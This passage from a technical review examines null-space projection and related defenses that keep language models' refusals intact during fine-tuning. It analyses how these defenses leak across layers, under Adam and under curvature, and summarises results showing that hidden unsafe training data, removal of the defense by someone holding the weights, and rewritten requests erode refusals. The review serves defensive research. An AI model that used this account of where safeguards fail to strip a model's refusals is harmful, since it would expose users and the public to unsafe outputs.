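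GuardSpace's adapters had a much higher rank than the baselines', which could have masked such a drawback in its accuracy figures. The activation overlaps that Ponkshe et al. measured don't show whether the drawback exists either, because they cover only the strongest directions at one token, while the adapter learns through the weak ones. A direct measure would be the energy-kept ratio for the task's own inputs Xₜ, ‖PXₜ‖² / ‖Xₜ‖², computed for each layer with the projector used in training.

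To measure how much the projector reduces accuracy, a team would have to train the same adapter with and without it, at the same rank and from the same starting weights, and compare accuracy throughout training. Repeating this at several truncation thresholds would show how accuracy falls as the projector protects more directions, as the tests of k did for SPF. Testing a random projector that leaves the same number of directions free would separate the loss due to overlap from the loss due to having fewer directions.

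The choice of task matters too. Math and news classification look little like harmful requests, but toxicity-detection inputs are often harmful prompts, and some questions about medicine or computer security resemble them. The SPF paper lists a toxicity-detection dataset, Toxic-chat, among its training tasks but reports SPF results only for harmful data, math and database code. If overlap is what limits learning, a projector built from harmful prompts should reduce accuracy most on a task like Toxic-chat.

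## Why protecting each layer may not protect the whole model

Fine-tuning usually changes many matrices at once, and each one has its own projector. For example, a LoRA run that adapts four matrices in each of 32 blocks changes 128 matrices. A user sees only the combined effect of these changes, so the protection has to hold from the first changed matrix through to the model's next word.

### When the guarantees add up

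If every changed matrix has an exact projector and the prompt was fully sampled, each changed matrix produces its old outputs, so the next one receives its old inputs. Wang and colleagues proved this for image classifiers, and the proof carries over to language models because everything between two changed matrices (the nonlinear function, the attention calculation, the rescaling of vectors) is a fixed computation. The next-token probabilities therefore stay the same, however large the updates are.

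*KUDA* (2026), which uses the projection for unlearning, also generalizes from one layer to the whole model and concludes that the model keeps its earlier abilities. That conclusion holds only for abilities that the sampled inputs cover.

Let x be the vector that a matrix W received before training, e the shift in that vector caused by changes in earlier layers, and D the matrix's update. The matrix's output then moves by

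(W + D)(x + e) − Wx = We + Dx + De

The term Dx is the leakage from the matrix's own projector. The term We is the shift from earlier layers, passed on by the old weights, and De is the new update applied to that shift. With exact projectors, Dx is zero in every layer, so no shift starts. Once any layer leaks, e is no longer zero in later layers.

### A leak that the next layer amplifies

Suppose the second of two layers has the protected inputs (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). The third coordinate is zero in every sampled input, so the projector allows updates that act on it. Training produces the update D₂ = r(0,0,5), where r is a unit vector. D₂ maps both protected inputs to zero, so the layer's projection is exact.

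The first layer has a truncated null space and leaks. On a protected prompt that used to give (1,0,0), it now gives (1,0,0.1). The second layer's update turns this into

D₂(1,0,0.1) = 0.5r

If the second layer's original weights ignore the third coordinate, the layer's output changes by 0.5, five times the leak in the first layer. A leakage test on the second layer would miss this change if it used the inputs recorded before training, because D₂ maps all of those to zero. To detect the change, the developer would have to run the protected prompts through the trained model and record the inputs again.

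The example could arise in a real model because a projector on the input side doesn't limit which output directions an update can write to. The first layer can therefore write into directions that the second layer's sample never used. The second layer's update acts only in those directions, and it may be large there. Over many layers the shift can grow or shrink. If ten layers each multiplied it by 1.5, a shift of 0.1 would become 5.8.

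According to *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*, the damage can also build up across tasks. An approximate null space disturbs the old tasks, which worsens the next estimate of their null space.

### Prompts, parameters and answers without protection

Even without a leak, the first changed layer's output shifts for a prompt outside the sample, because the prompt's vectors lie partly outside the protected span. The next layer acts on both this shift and the unprotected part of its original input.

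Updates to a matrix trained without a projector apply to every prompt, including the protected ones. If a developer projects the feed-forward updates but trains the attention matrices freely, the feed-forward projectors protect inputs that those layers may no longer receive. Some layers also add a bias term to their output regardless of the input. Bias terms can't be projected this way, so the developer has to freeze them.

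GuardSpace's guarantee also ends after the first token of the answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports an experiment on two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B), one given extra safety training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, they complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of harmful requests, respectively. When each answer was made to begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", compliance fell to 34.85% and 2.12%. This suggests that a refusal's opening words can largely determine the rest of the answer, though not always. These openings are several tokens long, so the guarantee covers only part of them.

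A shift in a model's token scores doesn't always change its answer. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a condition for a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. If the top token leads the runner-up by a margin m, and every token's score moves by less than m/2, the choice stays the same. For example, when the margin is above 1, shifts of up to 0.5 don't change the choice. To guarantee the same answer, the condition has to hold at every token of the answer, and a low average loss on old examples doesn't ensure that.

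### Projected gradients and projected steps

An optimizer can also undo the projection. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so weights with small gradients take steps about as large as weights with big ones. Suppose one row of a matrix has two entries and the protected key is (1,2). The projected gradient for this row must be a multiple of (2,−1), whose inner product with the key is 2 − 2 = 0. On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size and moves the row along (1,−1). The inner product of this direction with the key is 1 − 2 = −1, so the layer's output for the protected key changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so its step stays in the null space.

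In *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), agents that learned three games in sequence forgot the earlier ones when the gradient was projected before Adam processed it. The remedy was to project Adam's output instead. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating self-driving planners, found a similar problem with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The projected gradient had almost no component in the protected directions, but 10.4% of the change to the adapters' input-side matrices lay in them. With plain gradient descent, the change stayed outside the protected directions, apart from rounding errors.

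Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, compared the places where a projection can act. They trained the 0.5B-parameter model Qwen2.5 for 60 Adam steps on eight examples, while protecting the strongest 99% of each weight matrix's directions. Every version learned the examples.

| What they projected | Share of the weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on unrelated sentences |
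|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's step | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's step only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting only the step worked best. Projecting both the gradient and the step removed the leakage but did more damage than the version that leaked, so the damage doesn't depend only on the share of the change in protected directions. A likely reason is that Adam divides the projected gradient by its own size, which turns even a small gradient into a full-sized step, all of it in the few free directions. Chavan and colleagues take their protected directions from the weights rather than from sampled inputs, so the losses might differ for a projector like AlphaEdit's, but Adam's rescaling would be the same.

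*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* describes a related effect in methods that only weaken the gradient in protected directions. If a method halves the gradient there, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size also halves, and dividing by that estimate restores most of the step. The measured learning rate in those directions rose by a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted 2. In the hardest test, with eight overlapping text domains, forgetting was 12.5 to 12.8 with projection methods and 13.2 without protection. The paper includes Adam-NSCL among the methods that feed Adam a modified gradient, but Wang and colleagues' original algorithm projects Adam's step, so the poor results for Adam-NSCL in this comparison may not apply to the original.

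Putting the projector inside the layer avoids the problem. GuardSpace trains A and B in W′ + BAP, so the adapter stays in the null space however Adam updates A and B. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) similarly writes each update as a fixed null-space basis times a trainable matrix, and penalizes that matrix's size to limit leakage. NSPO projects the gradient, so its guarantee would fail under Adam. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) also projects gradients before AdamW, and explicitly does not claim exact preservation.

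Projecting the optimizer's step isn't always better in practice than projecting the gradient. Ma and colleagues trained Mistral (7B) to label sentiment with codes and tested it on 23 prompts it had answered correctly before. Their projection removes only the part of an update that would raise the average loss on 48 old examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still gave 5.4% of its old answers. Applying the projection to Adam's step raised this to 7.1%, and applying it to the gradient raised it to 97.8%. All the projected updates met the constraint to within numerical tolerance, so a model can lose nearly all its old answers while the constraint holds.

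One reason is that the constraint limits increases in the old loss only to first order. Suppose the old loss is (a² + b²)/2 and the weights are at a = 1, b = 0. The gradient is (1,0), so a step along (0,1) is perpendicular to it and satisfies the constraint. But a step of length 1, to (1,1), raises the loss from 0.5 to 1. Computing a new gradient before every step doesn't prevent this, because the loss curves upward along the step.

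### The theory of alignment collapse

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use curvature to explain why fine-tuned models lose refusals. They argue that fine-tuning can start in a direction that doesn't harm safety and then bend into directions that do.

They measure safety by the log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. For a small change Δ to all the weights, the loss of safety is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions, and S is the projector onto them (P, by contrast, removes protected directions). The fine-tuning loss has gradient g and a matrix of second derivatives H. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

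- Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- Training starts out perpendicular to these directions, so Sg is close to zero.
- Curvature bends the path toward them. The vector F^½SHg has a length of at least γ, a positive number.

They then treat training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

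−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The term −tg has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but ½t²Hg does have one. Movement in those directions therefore grows as t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴. Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the loss of safety by 16.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and s, which both start at zero, and safety depends only on s, falling by ½λs². If the fine-tuning loss is −a − as, training at first changes only a. As a grows, raising s also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so s starts to move. After training for time t, to leading order, a = t and s = t²/2, so safety has fallen by λt⁴/8.

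The main text assumes that the original model gives safe answers with exactly the ideal probabilities, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker local condition. The theory also assumes smooth functions, plain gradient descent and a short training time. The bending toward sensitive directions is also an assumption, and Springer and colleagues never measure γ because doing so would take too much computation. Their claim that the damage is inevitable therefore applies to models and tasks that meet the condition.

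The proof of the quartic law is also incomplete because it leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger for small t than the t⁴ term it is supposed to establish. The law can fail. Suppose safety in the two-weight example depends on s − a²/2 instead of s. All three parts of the condition still hold at the start, but s and a²/2 are both about t²/2 along the training path, so they cancel and almost no safety is lost. An appendix adds a requirement that the sensitive directions turn slowly, which excludes this example, but its proof has the same error term.

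### Whether the theory covers a fixed projector

The theorem describes training that follows the full gradient and starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions. It doesn't cover training in which a projector acts on every step. Such a projector keeps movement in the original sensitive directions at zero throughout training, however strongly the loss curves, so s in the example would stay at zero.

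Springer and colleagues nevertheless cite GuardSpace as an instance of the second part of their condition, and warn that projection protects only temporarily unless the developer keeps updating it. The warning is reasonable for methods that choose their protected directions in weight space. If safety depends on s − a²/2, a projector that fixes s at zero still lets a grow to t. The quantity s − a²/2 then falls to −t²/2 and the model loses λt⁴/8 of safety, whereas ordinary training would have done almost no harm. SPF recomputes its safety directions at every step and SafeAnchor does so after every domain, so both can track those directions as they change.

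Curvature does not weaken protection on the sampled prompts if every layer's updates are projected exactly, using a projector P built from that layer's inputs. The gradient of any output score on a sampled prompt, taken with respect to one weight matrix, is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an input to the matrix and δ depends on the later layers. Training can change δ, but exact projection at every layer keeps x the same. Since Px = 0, an update DP is perpendicular to δxᵀ for every δ, and the model's output on the prompt stays constant throughout training.

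Updating a projector can also weaken its protection. Chavan and colleagues tested a version of their method that recomputes the protected directions from the current weights every 10 steps. It learned new tasks better than the version with fixed directions, but lost about 3 to 5 more points of earlier ability on average. A direction that was protected at first can become partly free after an update. This result doesn't directly test the theory, because their directions come from the weight matrices, not the Fisher matrix.

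### What the collapse experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether safety is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, and whether changes along those directions predict harm. They estimated F from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, after randomly compressing each matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers, and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Then they fine-tuned two small models and computed an overlap score, DᵀFD, with each weight change D written as one long vector. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

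| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 (1.7B), LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | Llama 3.2 (3B), LoRA | Llama 3.2, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 math problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the overlap score was mostly higher for bad advice and harmful data than for harmless data. An exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because they damage safety. With LoRA, the score wasn't clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions, which the original F doesn't describe.

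The paper states that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama 3.2 with LoRA scored 1.10 after fine-tuning on the summaries and the math problems, compared with 1.11 before. The experiments also don't test the quartic law, which would require measuring harm at several points during training. None of them uses a projector.

### Damage in the last layers

*When Safety Routing Breaks* also studies the Fisher matrix, but for one weight matrix at a time. It uses the Fisher matrix's largest eigenvalue to measure how sharply an output depends on that weight matrix. The paper compares this value on 100 harmful requests with refusals and on 100 science questions, before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. In the second feed-forward matrix of the last block, the value rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science answers. It fell in the middle layers.

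The team takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disrupts the routing of harmful requests to refusals. However, the increase in curvature may result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. These gradients measure how far the model is from giving the refusal. If the model gives a refusal token a probability of 99%, the error at the output is about 0.01, and at 10% it is 0.9. Since the Fisher matrix uses squared gradients, this difference alone could raise the curvature several thousandfold. It doesn't explain why the curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones.

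In another test, the team copied the last block's output vector from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one at the first position of the answer. This restored 96.9% of the lost margin between refusal words and compliant words. A high figure was nearly guaranteed, because only a rescaling and the conversion to token scores come after that block. Copying vectors from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. The refusal signal still grew through the layers of the fine-tuned model, but a stronger compliance signal overtook it. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero, which also suggests that the model hadn't lost the ability to recognize harmful requests.

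The next table shows attack success on HEx-PHI for the developers' own chat models, without the extra safety training.

| Model and method | Before | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

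LoRA delayed the damage to Llama 3.1 but did not prevent it, so a safety test after a short training run can be misleading. Choosing harmless examples whose gradients conflict least with safety also helped only partly. For Llama 3.1 with 256 extra safety examples, attack success was 54.2% after training on harmless examples chosen this way and 83.0% after training on random ones.

Projecting only the last layers could fail even if most of the damage happens there. As the two-layer example shows, unprojected changes in earlier layers would give the last layers inputs that their projectors were not built for. Freezing the earlier layers and training only the last ones, with a projector on each, would avoid this, because the inputs to the first trained layer would never change. However, the model would have fewer weights for learning the new task. The study didn't test either arrangement.

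## Fine-tuning by an adversary

A projector protects refusals only while it is part of the training, so its value depends on who controls the training. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in three situations:

- A customer uploads harmless data to a provider's fine-tuning service. Nobody wants the model to lose its refusals, but ordinary training may weaken them.
- A customer hides unsafe examples in the uploaded data, and the provider trains on them.
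- Someone has a copy of the weights and runs the training without a provider.

When the provider runs the training, it can multiply every update by P, whatever data the customer uploads. The equation (W + DP)K = WK holds for any D, so with an exact projector, neither harmless nor unsafe data can change the outputs on the sampled prompts. But the customer's data still determine, through D, how the model's answers change on other prompts, and a hostile customer can choose examples to exploit this. Providers also screen uploaded data, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which specially written data passed the screening and still made models harmful.

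An attacker who holds the weights can fine-tune without the projector P. GuardSpace initializes its adapter so that the model's weights equal the original ones, so a model published at that point contains no trace of the projector. Huang and colleagues try to publish protection with the weights by adding a component after the model's last block, but this works only if the attacker leaves the component in place.

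Hossain and colleagues therefore regard defenses that act during or after fine-tuning as tools mainly for commercial providers. SaLoRA, AsFT, GuardSpace, SafeAnchor and SPF act during fine-tuning, and Safe LoRA, LSSF and CSULoRA act afterwards. A company that downloads an open model and trains it on its own harmless data can also use these defenses, since it has no reason to skip them.

### What the developers of each method tested

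The table lists the tests that each method's own team ran. The last two columns show the share of harmful requests that the model answered after plain fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the method. The teams used different prompts and judges, so the results can't be compared across rows.

| Method | Training data | Unsafe examples | Plain | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA, Llama 2 | Alpaca instructions | None | 23.7% | 3.5% |
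| WSR-Tune, Llama 2 | Math problems | None | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Safe LoRA, Llama 2 | 1,100 examples, mostly summaries | 100 | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| AsFT, Llama 2 | 1,000 examples, four tasks | 100 | 35.5% | 6.9% |
| GuardSpace, Llama 2 | 1,000 examples, mostly math | 200 | 60.0% | 2.4% |
| CSULoRA, Llama 3.2 | 20,000 examples | 1,000 | 60.6% | 1.7% |
| SPF, Llama 3.1 | 100 examples | 100 | 95.5% | 1.9% |

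SafeAnchor also used harmless data, fine-tuning on up to five domains in turn. None of these papers tested unsafe examples chosen to get around its defense. The results therefore cover customers with harmless data, careless customers and unsophisticated hostile ones, but not a customer who knows how the projector works or an attacker who holds the weights and removes the defense.

### Freezing weights in new coordinates

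Kim and colleagues' method, WSR-Tune, is closely related to null-space projection but blocks less of the fine-tuning update. It rewrites each weight matrix W as W̃ = WU, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of HHᵀ, and H holds the layer's inputs on harmful prompts and their refusals. The entry in row i and column j of W̃ is how strongly output i responds to the input direction uⱼ.

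For each entry, WSR-Tune sums the absolute gradients of the loss on the refusals, then freezes the 10% of entries with the largest sums. A large sum means that a small change to the entry would noticeably alter the refusals. Training changes the other entries, and the layer's weights are always computed as W̃Uᵀ.

WSR-Tune freezes single entries. Freezing the entry in row i and column j makes row i of the update D perpendicular to uⱼ, but other rows can still have a component along uⱼ, so each row has its own projector. If it froze the whole column for every direction that harmful prompts use, D would equal DP and the method would be a null-space projection.

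Even freezing whole columns protects the sample only if the frozen columns cover every direction the sample uses. In the three-dimensional example with the protected keys (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), the eigenvectors are about (0.85, 0.53, 0), (−0.53, 0.85, 0) and (0,0,1). If WSR-Tune freezes only the column for the first, training can still produce the update r(−0.53, 0.85, 0), which moves the outputs for the two keys by about −0.53r and 0.32r. An update of the same size along the frozen direction would have moved them by about 0.85r and 1.38r.

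One advantage of WSR-Tune's sample over GuardSpace's is that it includes the tokens of the refusals as well as the prompts, so it covers the positions after the first token of the answer.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the protected part of the weights overlaps with what a new task needs. On 256 safety examples and 256 math problems that they had not used to choose the frozen entries, those entries accounted for 53.0% of the energy (squared size) of the safety inputs and 35.9% of that of the math inputs. When they froze entries of the original matrix W instead, the shares were 32.1% and 28.7%. The new coordinates separate safety from math somewhat better, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete, and almost half of the safety energy still lies where training can change the response.

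### Do the new coordinates matter?

The team measured safety with AdvBench requests, both in their original form and as rewritten by each of three programs to get past refusals, and averaged the four attack success rates. After ordinary training of all weights on math, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average attack success rate of 20.78% and a math accuracy of 41.17%. With WSR-Tune, the figures were 6.90% and 38.99%. The original requests never succeeded in either case, so the whole difference in attack success comes from the rewritten ones.

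Most of this gain doesn't depend on the new coordinates. Freezing the most important entries of the original matrix lowered attack success to 9.17% and kept math accuracy at 40.41%. The gap between 9.17% and 6.90% is only somewhat larger than the differences between versions of WSR-Tune. Changing the output coordinates, which should make little difference, gave 8.21% and 8.38%. Freezing 1% of the entries gave 6.82%, and freezing 30% gave 8.07%. The much larger advantage mentioned earlier (14.67 against 33.95) comes from a Llama 2 model with different safety training.

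A version for LoRA adapters writes A in the new coordinates and freezes 30% of the entries of both A and B. This constraint is weaker because each entry of BA is a sum of products, which can change even if one factor in a product is frozen. In ten combinations of model and task, the LoRA version was safer than Safe LoRA in five and learned the task better in seven.

All of this training data was harmless. The rewritten requests test whether users can get past the refusals of a model fine-tuned in good faith, but not whether a customer can damage those refusals through the training data.

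### Earlier defenses in other teams' tests

Kim and colleagues also reran Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and AsFT on harmless data. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reran Safe LoRA and AsFT on data with up to 10% unsafe examples from AdvBench. Their method, PACT, finds 50 tokens, such as "cannot", that the chat model favors more than its base model does when refusing harmful requests. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's preferences among these tokens close to what they were before.

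The table shows attack success in percent. The rows with 0% unsafe data and a learning rate of 0.0003 are from Kim and colleagues' tests and show their average over four attacks. The other rows are from Wang and colleagues' tests, which use requests from the StrongREJECT collection. The step counts are calculated from the batch sizes and the number of examples, assuming that Kim and colleagues trained on all 7,473 GSM8K problems in the math runs.

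| Model and task | Unsafe data | Steps | Learning rate | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B), math | 0% | 1,400 | 0.0003 | 25.9 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 30.8 |
| Gemma-2 (9B), math | 0% | 1,400 | 0.0003 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), math | 0% | 1,400 | 0.0003 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), news | 0% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | not tested |
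| Qwen2.5 (7B), news | 5% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 73.2 | 71.6 | 23.3 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), news | 10% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 83.7 | 94.9 | 30.7 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), math | 10% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 71.3 | 15.7 | 9.3 | not tested |
| Gemma-2 (9B), math | 10% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 89.5 | 67.4 | 88.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), math | 10% | 7,500 | 0.00003 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 97.8 | not tested |

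SaLoRA did worst, leaving the model less safe than plain LoRA did in eight of Kim and colleagues' ten combinations of model and task. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* likewise found that SaLoRA barely helped when 5% of the data was harmful. The large reduction that SaLoRA's own team measured hasn't carried over to other teams' setups.

Safe LoRA was safer than plain LoRA in nine of the ten harmless combinations, but it sometimes reduced accuracy substantially. On news classification with Llama 2, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 83.2%. With unsafe data, its protection ranged from almost perfect on Llama 3.1 to none on the news task with Qwen2.5. AsFT was also safer than plain LoRA in nine of the ten harmless combinations, but in eight of them the models learned far less. On Gemma-2, math accuracy was 36.6% with AsFT and 70.7% with plain LoRA. In Wang and colleagues'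 tests, which used a learning rate ten times lower, models trained with AsFT learned the tasks about as well as with plain LoRA, but AsFT often failed to protect refusals.

Studies can even reach opposite conclusions about the same method on the same model and task. Zhang and colleagues, who used AsFT as a baseline for GuardSpace, also trained Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1 on math with 10% unsafe data. They measured harmfulness of 4.8% and 21.2% with AsFT, compared with 88.5% and 97.8% in the table. The cause isn't clear, because Wang and colleagues used 500 unsafe examples instead of 100, along with different prompts and a different judge.

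These reruns are also open to bias, because a team that proposes a new method has more reason to tune it than to tune its competitors. In both papers, the new method comes out ahead. Neither team reran GuardSpace. With PACT, Qwen2.5 still answered 29.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench collection after math training with 10% unsafe data.

### How durable safeguards have proved on open weights

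Researchers have more carefully tested the defenses meant to work even when an attacker has the weights. These defenses change the model before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. None of them is a projection method, but their history is a reason for caution about results that only a defense's developers have checked.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two such defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt format or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), which similarly found that papers proposing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while outside testers have confirmed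 resistance to several hundred at most.

Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of which had published defenses built in. For each pair of model and attack, they searched 40 training configurations for the one that made the model's answers most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, by more than 10%. They scored answers with StrongREJECT's judge, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request. For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74.

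They then built seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models. Four of the defenses left the average score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The model that TAR's own team published scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

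A weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, is closer to what a customer might do by hiding unsafe examples in a fine-tuning dataset. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the settings of one defense, Booster, to this attack. Booster then lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base model Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, every version of Booster ended at 0.82 or higher. The measured effectiveness of a defense can therefore depend heavily on the model and the strength of the attack.

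Zloczower and colleagues varied the length of the attack. They applied six defenses to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

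The exception was the Zephyr model defended with VAA. It never exceeded 0.069, but it had lost much of its ability before the attack began, scoring 42.5% on a set of general questions compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once and note that an attacker could train for longer than they did.

They explain that the failures occur because nothing enforces the protection after release. A provider's projector, however, acts at every training step. If every changed layer has an exact projector, neither longer training nor the curvature that pulls ordinary training toward unsafe directions changes the model's outputs on the sampled prompts. But larger updates increase both the shift on unsampled prompts and the leakage from an approximate projector, so projection defenses also need tests with long training and high learning rates.

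### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test of a projection defense would model a provider that runs the training and a customer who wants the model to become harmful. It would need:

- Training data that someone outside the defense's team chooses with knowledge of how the projector works. Providers would do best to assume that such customers exist.
- Several shares of unsafe data, up to 100%, and several learning rates, with the worst result reported as well as the average.
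- Safety scores at many points during training, continuing well past the point where the model has learned the task. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from research on adversarial attacks that few realistic attackers can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
- Harmful requests of kinds that the preservation set leaves out, both in plain form and in forms rewritten to get past refusals.
- The leakage ‖DK‖ in every changed layer, measured on the inputs that reach the layer after training. This would tell a failure of the projector apart from a gap in the sample.
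- Baselines with the same adapter rank and an equal effort at tuning, as well as a projector built from harmless prompts.
- Accuracy on the new task, general ability and refusals of harmless requests.
- Several random seeds, since differences of a few points between single runs mean little.

The training for such a test takes little compute. The LoRA version of WSR-Tune takes about 16 minutes on one NVIDIA B200 chip, including preparation. Testing three shares of unsafe data, three learning rates and three seeds requires 27 runs, or about seven hours per model. Runs ten times as long would take about three days, and generating and judging the answers would add to that.
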